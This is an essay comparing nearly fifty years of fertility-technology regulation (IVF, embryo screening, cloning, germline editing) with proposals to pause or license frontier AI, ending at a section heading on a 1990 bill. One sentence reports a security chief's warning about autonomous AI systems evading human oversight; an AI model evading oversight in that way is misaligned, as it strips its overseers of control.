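# What the regulation of reproductive technologies teaches about pacing transformative AI

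## Fertility technologies and the meaning of pacing

Assisted reproductive technology covers medical procedures that handle eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body to bring about a pregnancy. The best known is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), where a laboratory joins egg and sperm in a dish and a doctor places the resulting embryo in a womb. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born on 25 July 1978, according to the Nobel Prize's *Robert G. Edwards*, a short biography of the British physiologist who developed the method. When the Nobel Assembly (2010) awarded Edwards the prize in medicine, it said that infertility affects more than one couple in ten, so potential demand was large from the start. In *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million*, Lyne (2025) reports an estimate of 10 to 13 million IVF births by 2018 and, with preliminary figures added, 13 to 17 million by 2024.

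In vitro fertilization let doctors work with embryos outside the body. They could read an embryo's DNA, replace some of its parts and, in principle, edit its genes or clone an adult. Each of these possibilities alarmed some people, and since 1978 governments, medical societies and scientists have tried to slow some of them, steer others and stop one or two altogether.

People who argue about artificial intelligence have also taken an interest in that record. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies train on enormous quantities of data and which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. If frontier models turn into transformative AI within a few years, laws, safety tests and labour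 markets may not adapt in time, so some people want development to slow down. Others reply that delay also harms people, for example when a cure comes five years late, and that a country that slows down will fall behind one that does not. Neither side can test its view by experiment, so both look for precedents. Fertility medicine offers a long one, with nearly fifty years of attempts in many countries to control procedures that some people badly wanted and others wanted to forbid.

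### What each technology does

Britain has had a dedicated fertility regulator since 1991, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses clinics and embryo research. According to the HFEA's patient guide, *In vitro fertilisation (IVF)*, a course of IVF usually takes four to six weeks. The woman first takes hormones so that her ovaries produce several eggs. A doctor collects the eggs in about half an hour, under sedation or general anaesthetic, and the laboratory mixes them with sperm or, if the sperm are few or weak, injects a single sperm into an egg. After the embryos have grown for two to six days, an embryologist picks the strongest for transfer to the womb. The clinic normally freezes the other good ones, because transferring two at once raises the chance of twins and the health risks that come with them. Lyne gives a live birth rate per cycle of around 30 per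 cent for a woman of 35 and 10 per cent for a woman of 42.

Embryo testing adds a step between growing embryos and transferring them. The NHS Genomics Education Programme's *Preimplantation genetic testing* explains that the laboratory usually removes a few cells between day five and day seven, checks their DNA for a disease-causing variant, and passes on only the embryos that lack it. The test helps a couple choose among existing embryos without changing their genes, so it cannot help a couple whose embryos all carry the variant. The original form of the test looks for one faulty gene that runs in the family. A newer version, polygenic screening (PGT-P), scores each embryo on many genes at once. The Progress Educational Trust's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* lists height, IQ and common diseases among the things companies try to predict. These scores are much weaker evidence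 than a single-gene test because many small genetic effects and the environment together shape such traits.

Mitochondrial donation deals with a narrower problem. Mitochondria produce a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own. A child gets them from the mother's egg, and faulty ones may cause serious illness or death. A team in Newcastle uses a technique called pronuclear transfer, which moves the nuclear DNA from the mother's fertilised egg into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and no nucleus of its own. The NHS Genomics Education Programme puts the parents' share of the child's DNA at around 99.9 per cent. *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22 women had begun or completed the procedure, with eight live births.

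Reproductive cloning also moves a nucleus into an emptied egg, but the nucleus comes from a body cell of an existing person. Scientists then prompt the egg to divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. A baby from such an embryo would carry that person's nuclear DNA and have no second genetic parent. This method has produced sheep and other mammals, but there is no verified case of a human baby.

Germline editing is the only technology in the series that changes the sequence of the nuclear DNA. It edits an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, and descendants inherit the change because every cell that grows from the embryo copies it, including later eggs and sperm. The main tool is CRISPR, which the University of Cambridge likens to molecular scissors that cut DNA at a chosen place. The cell may then repair the cut badly. Base editing, a more recent variant, nicks only one strand and changes a single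 letter out of roughly three billion. Zimmer (2026), in the *New York Times*, describes how Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used it on fertilised eggs and two-cell embryos to alter two genes, one that affects cholesterol and one that directs the production of fetal haemoglobin. The group saw none of the large-scale damage that CRISPR often causes, but in some embryos the editor changed only some of the cells, which could have caused medical problems in a baby. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reports that the risks rule out clinical use for now.

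### From Louise Brown to 2026

- 1978: Lesley Brown gives birth to Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, in England.
- 1982: The British government commissions the Warnock committee to examine the new science and, as Alghrani, in *Regulating Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, recounts, to allay public fears about it.
- 1990: A London team reports the first pregnancies from tested embryos.
- 1990: Parliament passes the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, under which the HFEA starts work the following year.
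- 1996: Researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland clone a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe.
- 2001: Britain makes it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman.
- 2008: Parliament amends the 1990 Act and leaves most of its structure in place.
- 2012: Scientists work out how to aim CRISPR at a chosen stretch of DNA.
- 2015: Britain becomes the first country to legalise mitochondrial donation; Davis (2025), in *Eight babies born in UK following mitochondrial donation*, dates Australia's law to 2022.
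- 2016: David Liu's group at Harvard introduces base editing.
- 2018: The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announces the first births from gene-edited embryos.
- 2021: The World Health Organization publishes a governance framework for human genome editing.
- 2023: The press reports the first British births after mitochondrial donation, two years before, as Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* notes, the Newcastle team publishes its findings.
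- 2024: New Chinese ethical guidelines, which *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* discusses, rule out placing edited embryos in a womb.
- 2025: The Newcastle team describes its eight children, none of whom, according to Newcastle Hospitals, shows signs of mitochondrial DNA disease.
- February 2026: The British regulator publishes an explanation of why polygenic screening is unlawful, a position that the HFEA (2026) repeats in committee papers in June.
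- June 2026: Egli's group posts its base-editing results.

### Slowing, channelling and stopping

In arguments about technology, "pacing" covers any deliberate attempt to influence when a technology arrives, how far it spreads or what people do with it. That is too broad to test against a historical record, and it combines at least three different results. Slowing makes a use of a technology arrive later or spread less than it otherwise would have. Channelling lets a technology spread, but only for certain uses, in certain places or under certain conditions. Stopping prevents a use entirely while the obstacle remains.

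A hypothetical clinic treats 400 couples a year and plans to sell all of them a new embryo test from January 2030. If a regulator first demands three years of safety data, it slows the clinic, which starts selling the test to all 400 couples in 2033. If the regulator instead lets the clinic start on time but only for the 30 couples with a serious inherited disease in the family, it is channelling the test. The other 370 couples may well feel stopped, and at this clinic they are, but the test is in use and doctors are gaining experience with it. If the law forbids the test outright, the clinic still sells none in 2040.

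Stopping, slowing and channelling can overlap in practice. If 50 of the 400 couples fly abroad for the forbidden test, the ban has stopped the clinic from offering it but only slowed its use. A moratorium, a halt meant to end once stated conditions are met, looks like a stop on its first day but turns out to be a delay if the regulator lifts it in 2035. Britain's regulation of embryo testing is the clearest real example of channelling. Clinics may test embryos to avoid more than 2,000 conditions, according to the HFEA's *Approved PGT-M and PTT conditions*, but may not use the tests for polygenic scores.

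### The mechanisms

Public opinion acts indirectly, through voters, patients and investors. Licensing is more direct, because the law forbids an activity unless a public authority has approved it in advance. The HFEA approves mitochondrial donation patient by patient, and had approved 35 patients by 1 July 2025. A government can also withhold money, as the American federal government does for research on human embryos, though private money may replace it. Nucleus Genomics, a company that sells embryo screening, will support the next stage of Egli's work. Professional guidelines are rules that a profession writes for its own members. In January 2026 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not use polygenic screening at this time, but companies in the United States went on selling it. A ban requires no case-by-case judgement, since nobody can apply for an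 exception.

International summits and the documents they produce have the widest reach but the least force. The World Health Organization's 2021 framework recommended a review of its implementation after three years. According to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, no such review had appeared by the end of 2025.

### The counterfactual problem

Saying that a rule slowed a technology means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. *The role of the regulator*, Chain's speech on the HFEA's thirtieth anniversary, gives fewer than 7,000 IVF cycles in Britain in 1991 and around 70,000 thirty years later. This tenfold growth under licensing does not show whether licensing slowed IVF. Without licensing, the number might have grown fifteenfold, or only fivefold if licensing reassured patients who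 would otherwise have stayed away.

Technical difficulty explains a good part of why germline editing has hardly spread, so its absence from ordinary clinics can't be attributed entirely to the laws that forbid it in many countries. In 2020, Egli's group used CRISPR on embryos that had inherited a mutation for blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost long stretches of DNA or the whole chromosome. Results like these would deter a careful clinic even in a country with no law on the subject.

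A third explanation is that there may be few customers. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, argues in Zimmer's article that ordinary IVF with embryo screening makes far more sense than a new technique with many open questions. Couples who can already avoid passing on a disease have little reason to want their embryos edited. The companies that hope to sell editing have mostly had ordinary business trouble. 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, describes two American start-ups that closed within a year. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money, and Manhattan Genomics broke up after its founders disagreed over where to operate. The law may have contributed to that dispute, since rules on embryo research differ from place to place. Neither closure ended the field. Another firm, Preventive, had raised nearly 30 million dollars, and one of Manhattan's founders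 started Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin hopes to show that the benefits of editing outweigh the risks.

Comparing each case with another, most obviously the same technology in another country, can help show whether regulation made the difference, though not conclusively. Polygenic screening is sold in the United States and unlawful in Britain, yet the scientific advice in the two countries is nearly the same. Thompson's *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* cites the American society's verdict in support of the HFEA's own. The statute is therefore a plausible reason why British clinics do not offer the scores. The comparison is imperfect because British couples have been sending their embryos' data to American companies. A British clinician who chose an embryo based on the results would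 be breaking the law, but the number of embryos chosen this way in Britain is probably not zero.

Chain reports that multiple births after IVF in Britain fell from 25 per cent to 6 per cent over an earlier twelve-year period, and credits co-operation between the regulator, the professional bodies and the clinics. This happened without formal powers. But embryo freezing also improved, which made it easier to transfer one embryo and keep the rest for later. In Australia, which the HFEA does not regulate, the rate is now below 3 per cent. Australia has its own rules and public funding, so it doesn't show what happens without regulation, but its low rate suggests that better technology contributed to the fall in Britain.

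Mitochondrial donation has reached only about 22 women in a decade. The cause might be the HFEA's insistence on approving each patient, or simply that few women carry such mutations and have no other option. The most useful comparison may be embryo testing for single-gene disorders, which the HFEA regulates more lightly, approving each condition once and leaving the choice of patients to clinics. If testing has reached a much larger share of the families who could benefit, the patient-by-patient approvals would be a more likely cause of the low number. If the shares are similar, the low number would mostly reflect the rarity of the disease.

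## Three views of what the history teaches

Nobody can know how reproductive technologies would have developed since 1978 without regulation, so people who want different things for AI can all cite this history in support. Campaigners for a pause take it as proof that a society can choose not to build a technology. Admirers of the British system care less about the bans than about the order of events, in which a public inquiry set the limits and a licensing body then applied them. Sceptics answer that the rules mostly banned what doctors could not yet do or what few patients wanted, and that AI companies face neither obstacle.

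### Restraint is possible

The best-known version of this view is a sentence and a footnote in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop voluntarily. To readers who thought this unrealistic, the signatories replied, "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society." The footnote gives four examples: human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger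 abilities) and eugenics.

By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, but they don't show that all those people had carefully considered the history in the footnote. The institute's staff drafted the text with a few outside experts, and the other signatories first saw it when they were asked to sign. The four examples also differ in how well they support the claim. Governments practised eugenics for decades before they gave it up. He Jiankui's germline modification experiment in China had already led to the birth of three children. Of the two reproductive examples, only cloning fits the claim without qualification.

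On 31 March 2023, nine days after the letter came out, the Future of Life Institute's staff cited a different precedent, the Asilomar conference of 1975, in their *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Biologists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and at Asilomar they agreed which experiments to forbid and how to do the others safely. The staff credit the conference with much of the later progress in biotechnology, and so argue that pausing can speed a field up in the end. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, describes the halt as "totally informal and non-binding" in Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* (2015), and the scientists lifted it once they had their guidelines. Asilomar is decent evidence that researchers will stop for a while when their peers ask them to, but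 it tells us little about whether they would stop for good. Blue and Hogan (2024) object to the Asilomar model, in which invited experts write the rules for their own field, and argue that the institute copied this fault in its own AI conference and principles.

In 2024 Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, looked instead at the people who had said that nobody could stop human cloning, and found many of them in old issues of the technology magazine WIRED. In June 1997 Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote there that fear of clones was a kind of racism. The March 1998 cover showed an invented cloned girl, and the story inside was about fictional biologists who defied President Clinton's moratorium on federal funding for human cloning research. In the same issue Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced that he would clone a person, wrote that someone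 else would do it if he did not. On its February 2001 cover, WIRED promised a human clone within twelve months. Michael Bishop, the president of the company Infigen, was sure that somebody was already doing it because the procedure was "too bloody easy". Infigen closed in 2003 after losing a patent dispute.

None of these WIRED forecasts came true. Scientific American's *Cloning of a Human* also treats human cloning as seemingly inevitable since Dolly, though it stresses how difficult the process is.

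Karpf concludes that inevitability "was never more than a framing device", one that lets advocates skip the argument about whether anybody should want what they predict. He thinks the forecasts failed because forecasters pictured a lone genius who breaks the rules, whereas a real team would have had to deceive its university's ethics board, falsify its annual reviews and stake every member's career on a procedure that had taken 277 attempts in sheep. Basic research is also expensive. Karpf argues that private investors will accept a known risk but avoid fields in which nobody can tell whether there will ever be a product, so the growth of a branch of science depends largely on public money. He applies the lesson to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who says that others will build artificial general intelligence if his company does not. Karpf would like Altman to explain why this future is desirable.

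The same dispute has since moved to AI as a whole. In July 2025, Garrison Lovely argued in The Guardian against the "effective accelerationists", a Silicon Valley movement whose manifesto compares progress to a ratchet that turns only one way. Much like Karpf, Lovely replies that technology comes from deliberate human choices.

Karpf has shown that confident people were wrong about cloning, but not quite that withheld funding made them wrong. His own account gives a good deal of weight to the difficulty of the science, which would have proved WIRED wrong under any president.

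Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, makes the broadest case for restraint. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) he lists technologies that governments or firms considered and then delayed, abandoned or never built. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered ended without a weapon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb was never built, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early relative of the internet. None of his cases concerns reproduction, but his argument about how people count such cases also applies to cloning and germline editing. He argues that people remember the dangerous weapons that exist and mostly forget the proposals that were dropped. Those who do remember a dropped proposal tend to assume that it would never have worked,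 and so they mistake a decision for a technical failure.

A made-up example shows how far this could distort the picture. Suppose governments and firms seriously considered 100 technologies, built 40 and dropped 60, and historians remember all 40 but only ten of the 60. Restraint then seems to have happened in ten of 50 cases, or 20 per cent, when the true share is 60 per cent. But if 45 of the 60 would never have worked, people held back from only 15 of the 55 feasible technologies, or 27 per cent. Maas is right that the usual count runs low, but a corrected count also has to exclude ideas that failed on their own, and he concedes that motives are often hard to establish. In some of his cases, decision-makers thought the technology impossible or too expensive, and in others they were fighting one another. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few.

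In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition rather than a pause. Chase Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the text of the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They would lift it only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and when the public strongly supports it. The prohibition has no end date, whereas the pause proposed in 2023 could have ended after six months regardless of what anyone had learned. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that the two conditions had been met.

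Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed both documents, denies that the statement is a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. He calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures from developers who themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. But a halt with stated conditions for ending it is a moratorium. Russell's point is about who carries the burden of proof, which fertility regulators routinely place on the clinic. The statement cites no historical precedent, but it depends on one, because the request makes sense only if a prohibition can hold for as long as the experts disagree.

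Alongside the statement, the institute released a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. The poll deserves some caution because the institute published it to launch its own campaign. Even if the figures are exact, they measure what people want, not whether such a preference has ever held a technology back.

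### Public inquiry, then licences

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, directs a project on AI and geopolitics at the University of Cambridge. Her book *AI Needs You* draws lessons from the space race, IVF and the internet. *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, her summary of the book, argues that no technology is neutral, because politics and culture determine whose work gets funded and how a society receives the result. She is hopeful because scientists and politicians have worked with the public before, even at the height of the Cold War, when the superpowers agreed on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

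IVF is her domestic example. The Warnock committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, proposed clear limits, above all the 14-day rule on growing human embryos in the laboratory. Harding argues that this moral and legal clarity helped British science. Researchers could plan careers around experiments they knew were legal, and the rules attracted investors who would otherwise have feared that Parliament might soon close the clinics they funded. A review of the book in the Morning Star highlights the political half of the argument, that the committee won agreement on its rules during the culture wars of the 1980s and that British parties stopped fighting over IVF while American parties did not.

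Harding admires how IVF was channelled by rules made early and in public. She does not wish it had arrived later, and on her account the rules may even have helped it spread.

Another Harding, the Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe, raised the idea in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, during a debate on how to keep advanced AI controllable. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had earlier warned of autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. Baroness Harding said Warnock had settled public opinion on what ought to be done, as opposed to what could be done, and called the result a British model for a global technology that had raised both great hopes and great fears (Hansard, 2026). She argued that scientists at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, can find out what a model does, but that Britain also needs ethicists,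 philosophers and social scientists to work out what such models should do. She asked whether the government would consider something like the Warnock inquiry. Lord Leong, replying for the government, spoke about testing, investment and skills and did not take up the request.

She asked again on 26 January. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that the institute already works with other research bodies on the implications for society and the economy, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill* records that in June 2026 a peer opening a debate on a possible AI bill still described the government's approach as largely "wait-and-see".

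In a further debate on 29 January (Hansard, 2026), peers cited the Warnock committee as a precedent for two different policies. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath wanted an international moratorium on superintelligence. He cited Warnock because she had thought through the moral question before the technology was available, and because her framework had become a national advantage. Lord Tarassenko believed that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He supported Baroness Harding's commission instead, and wanted ministers to consult on a law compelling companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute, which now relies on voluntary agreements. Lord Clement-Jones recalled that a Lords committee on AI had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier, with no result. The British settlement can support either side. Clinics work under licence, an arrangement Lord Tarassenko might favour, but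 no licence can extend an embryo experiment beyond fourteen days, which is closer to what Lord Hunt wants.

Canon Mike Williams, in *Book Review*, objects to Verity Harding's use of the case because one country's success may be a poor guide to a global industry and because the British were slow. Nine years passed between the government's decision to set up the Warnock committee in 1982 and the start of the licensing authority in 1991. An AI inquiry that opened in 2026 and kept to that timetable would lead to its first licence in 2035. Admirers of the model can fairly answer that the inquiry took only two years and that governments took the rest. But ministers would have to act on an AI inquiry too, so it could face the same delay.

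### Difficulty and weak demand

Greely does not oppose regulation, but he made the sceptics' point well. In March 2015 he and seventeen others published a call in *Science* to discourage anyone from making gene-edited babies while scientists and governments discussed the implications. Shortly afterwards, in a piece for Stanford Law School, he explained that some people felt science had promised never to alter the human germline. It was "an easy promise to make when it was impossible", he wrote, like the promise not to clone people. Around 2000, scientists gave up nothing immediate by promising not to clone babies, and Greely noted that the promise made it easier for them to win acceptance for cloning embryos as a source of stem cells.

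The remark also applies to the British case. Baroness Harding admires the 14-day rule because Warnock's committee proposed it when embryos survived only a couple of days in the laboratory. To a sceptic, the same fact means the rule demanded little, because it forbade an experiment that nobody could perform. It is hard to tell foresight from an easy promise until the experiment becomes possible. The rule has lasted for forty years, as Harding told the Lords, and the renewed debate over it is beginning to show how strong it is.

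Weak demand is the other half of the sceptical case. Greely could think of only three kinds of couple who would need germline editing to have a healthy child. In the first, one parent carries two copies of the gene for a dominant illness such as Huntington's disease, so every child inherits it. In the second, both parents have the same recessive illness, such as cystic fibrosis. In the third, the woman has an illness caused by her mitochondrial DNA, though Greely thought mitochondrial donation would be simpler and probably safer for her than editing. Nearly everyone else at risk can use embryo testing, or test the fetus and consider an abortion. Some parents may want taller or cleverer children, but he knew of no trait other than disease for which a single variant could confidently be expected to bring a substantial advantage.

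His last reason is a little awkward for the sceptics. He expected germline editing to stay controversial, and few clinics or companies to take on that controversy for so small a benefit. Controversy is a social obstacle, and on this reasoning it deters people most when the benefit is small, so it is hard to credit weak demand alone. Neither disapproval nor weak demand stopped He Jiankui three years later. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, calls the absence of any attempt at cloning "a real mystery", given that many countries never banned it.

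The economist David Friedman had stated the general rule in *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including about AI* (Cato Unbound, 2018). He argues that a new technology does not need acceptance everywhere, because the world has many countries with different religions, politics and prejudices, and one willing country is enough. He tells those who would like to stop the train that it "is not equipped with brakes". Friedman limits the rule to useful technologies, which lets him easily account for the absence of human clones. If hardly anyone has a use for a cloned child, no country gains much by allowing one. AI that can do paid work is useful to almost everybody, so his rule predicts that somebody will build it whatever the others decide.

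Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who has argued that an indefinite pause is improbable, doubts that cloning is a precedent at all. His main reason is that well-funded companies are already trying hard to build general AI, and he believes that none ever tried as hard to clone a person. Maas, from the other camp, partly agrees. He writes that past restraint came more easily when development was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public was averse to it. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI.

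In the Lords debate of 29 January, Lord Markham added a security argument. Nuclear weapons need large plants that other states can observe, and North Korea acquired them regardless. He thinks superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a country that stopped alone would restrict only itself. Three weeks earlier, by contrast, Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park had said that the most advanced systems depend on chips that only scarce machines can make, and that those chips sit in massive data centres, so governments can intervene at several points.

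### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, which history can't settle. Much of the rest is about what people did or failed to do.

One question is whether anyone with the skill, money and wish to do something forbidden ever held back because of the rule. What happened to the people who tried, or said they would, is better evidence than the number of cloned babies, which both Karpf and the sceptics would expect to be zero. If regulators closed their laboratories or their funders withdrew, the rules helped to stop them. If their embryos died after a few divisions, they failed for biological reasons. Karpf's argument about money needs a similar check of whether private investors in the United States replaced the funds that the federal government withheld from embryo research.

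Verity Harding's case depends on the Warnock report having caused what followed it. British fertility medicine grew after the report, but it also grew in countries that held no such inquiry, and comparing them with Britain would show how much legal clarity contributed. It also matters whether the committee settled public opinion, as Harding believes, or recorded a view most people already held. If opinion was moving towards IVF anyway, as families got to know children conceived that way, an inquiry into AI could follow Warnock's procedure exactly and still not settle public opinion.

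Researchers can test Friedman's claim that some country will be willing. Patients do travel for treatments that their own governments forbid, and the number who go shows how effective a ban is when people can cross borders. A ban that stops nine couples in ten has slowed the practice considerably, even though the tenth couple gets treated. The births of gene-edited babies in 2018 are a harder test of the same idea, because they happened after scientists had publicly asked one another to wait. Evidence could show, at least in part, whether others held back afterwards because they feared prison, because they respected their colleagues or because editing still damaged embryos.

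The remaining disagreement concerns AI itself. Even if the history does contain a rule that held back able and willing people, that rule would support the campaigners' case only if the companies that build frontier models resemble those people in the ways that made the rule work. Lord Markham and Lord Goldsmith contradict each other on how easily anyone could hide the work.

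## Did public opinion set the pace?

If public hostility held these technologies back, we would expect people to have been hostile before each one spread, and their views to have softened before the rules were relaxed. The early evidence of public opinion on IVF is thin. According to Reason's *Americans Afraid of Genome-Editing to Cure Sick Kids*, most Americans polled by Harris in 1969 thought that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", but the article gives no percentage, sample or question wording.

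Few people were following the debate over human IVF then. Bernard Barber, a sociologist who advised the Ford Foundation while it was helping to fund Robert Edwards's research, told an American government panel in 1978 that the debate had stayed among small, well-informed elites. The appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) includes his statement and reprints the two main polls taken after Louise Brown's birth. Ford stopped funding Edwards only because its scientific advisers thought other research was more promising.

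Britain's Medical Research Council, a public funder of medical science, also turned down a 1971 funding application from Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011; PGD is an older name for embryo testing) explains that the council and much of the medical profession thought it unethical to transfer IVF embryos without satisfactory evidence that the babies would face no extra risk of abnormality. So before 1978, the doubts that could slow IVF came mostly from scientists and funders.

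### The polls of August 1978

Gallup interviewed a national sample of Americans from 4 to 7 August 1978, starting ten days after the first IVF birth, and 93 per cent had heard or read about it. The interviewers described IVF for a married couple using their own egg and sperm, and said the baby was born "like other babies". They then said that some people opposed the operation as "not natural", while others favoured it because it gave a husband and wife a child they could not otherwise have. When asked which view was closer to their own, 60 per cent of respondents favoured the operation, 27 per cent opposed it and 13 per cent had no opinion. Fifty-three per cent said they would undergo it themselves if they wanted a child and could not have one. Gallup's original report mentions at least 1,500 interviews, while Kiefer (2003), in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, gives 2,684 interviews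 and 28 per cent opposed.

The reported poll result from 1969 concerns God's will, while Gallup's 1978 question described a married couple with a medical problem. The same person could easily have been hostile to the first and friendly to the second, so the two polls don't establish that one healthy baby changed the country's mind. Religion mattered less in 1978 than the earlier poll might suggest. Catholics favoured the operation by 56 to 32 although their Church had called it illicit, and people who had been to church in the past week favoured it by 51 to 35.

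Harris questioned 1,501 women by telephone over almost the same days, for *Parents* magazine. Only 52 per cent approved of the procedure, 24 per cent disapproved and 24 per cent were unsure. Support varied widely when Harris specified the patients. The procedure should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, according to 85 per cent of the women, but only 22 per cent said the same for single women unable to have children and 11 per cent for lesbians and homosexuals. Sixty-three per cent favoured prohibiting the procedure until further testing had shown its effect on birth defects, while 24 per cent favoured offering it at once. The women opposed federal money for the research by 50 per cent to 42.

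Later polls show more support, though nobody seems to have asked Americans the same question throughout the period. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that 82 per cent of Americans called IVF morally acceptable and 10 per cent morally wrong in May 2024, when Gallup first included it in its yearly survey of moral attitudes. Australia has a longer series. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that support there for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 per cent in 1981 to 86 per cent in 2001. The 1981 figure matters more than the rise, because Australia's first IVF births came only around that year, so about three-quarters of Australians accepted the treatment before many of them could have met a child born from it.

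Public acceptance of IVF has not settled the argument about embryos. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 49 per cent of respondents said destroying frozen embryos is moral and 43 per cent said it is not. In a poll that July by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 62 per cent wanted to protect access to IVF (*Most support protecting access to IVF*, 2024). A quarter favoured a law against destroying leftover embryos, and four in ten neither favoured nor opposed one.

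### Cloning and germline editing

Cloning shows that familiarity does not always bring acceptance. CNN/Time's *America* (1997), a poll of 1,005 adults taken the month Dolly the sheep was announced, found that 74 per cent thought human cloning was against God's will. A majority had raised much the same objection to test-tube babies in 1969, but the opposition to cloning lasted. The Center for Genetics and Society's *CGS Summary of Public Opinion Polls*, a collection of more than 60 surveys compiled by an American advocacy group that opposes heritable gene editing, includes Gallup's yearly question on the morality of human cloning. The share calling it morally wrong was 88 per cent in May 2001 and 84 per cent in May 2023, and the share who found it acceptable never rose above 16 per cent.

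The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* presents IVF as the model for how fears of reproductive technology fade. Fears of cloning have not faded in the same way, even after more than twenty years. One reason may be that nobody has produced a healthy cloned child for the public to see. Another may be that few people can imagine wanting one. Only 7 per cent in the CNN/Time poll would have cloned themselves given the chance, whereas over half of Gallup's 1978 sample could imagine having IVF.

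Public opinion on germline editing depends on what the edit is for. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *America* (1986), a survey for the agency that then advised Congress on technology, already showed this pattern. The table compares it with later polls from the Center's collection, with the percentage in favour first and the percentage against second.

| Survey | To prevent or treat serious disease | To enhance the child |
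|---|---|---|
| United States, 1986, US Office of Technology Assessment | 84–15 (a usually fatal disease) | 44–53 (intelligence) |
| United States, January 2016, STAT and Harvard | 26–65 (lower risk of serious disease) | 11–83 (intelligence or physical traits) |
| United States, April–May 2018, Pew | 72–27 (a disease present at birth) | 19–80 (intelligence) |
| United States, December 2018, AP-NORC | 71–16 (an incurable disease) | 12–69 (capabilities such as intelligence) |
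| Britain, March 2022, Ipsos | 53–13 (a severe or life-threatening condition) | 20–49 (traits such as height) |

In the most recent British poll, which YouGov ran in August 2024, 82 per cent of respondents accepted gene editing to avoid passing on hereditary disorders, but 72 per cent rejected it as a way to change people's appearance.

The 2016 poll is the outlier. STAT and Harvard (2016) found Americans largely opposed to editing the genes of unborn babies, even against serious disease, and nothing that happened in the next three years explains a rise in support from 26 to 71 per cent. The polls asked different questions, and small changes in wording can alter the results a lot on this subject. In December 2018, a month after He Jiankui announced the first edited babies, AP-NORC found 71 per cent support for changing "an unborn baby's genes" to prevent incurable diseases, but 60 per cent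 for editing "a developing embryo" to prevent the same diseases. Pew found a larger gap that year. Although 72 per cent accepted editing to treat a disease the baby would have at birth, only 33 per cent accepted developing the technique if that relied on testing it on embryos.

Many poll respondents have also never considered the question they are answering. When Pew asked in November 2021 about editing to reduce a baby's risk of serious disease, 44 per cent had heard nothing about it. Asked whether widespread use would be good for society, 30 per cent said yes, 30 per cent said no and 39 per cent were unsure. A poll from May 2015, soon after Greely and his colleagues had asked scientists to wait, found that 72 per cent of Americans favoured a moratorium on human applications of such techniques, but 27 points of that came from people who were undecided until the interviewer pressed them.

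Many governments nevertheless forbid any pregnancy with an edited embryo, whether the edit is meant to prevent muscular dystrophy or increase height. For disease, such laws are stricter than the average respondent in most of these polls would want, so it is hard to argue that public hostility keeps the technology out of clinics.

### Powell's bill and the vote of 1990

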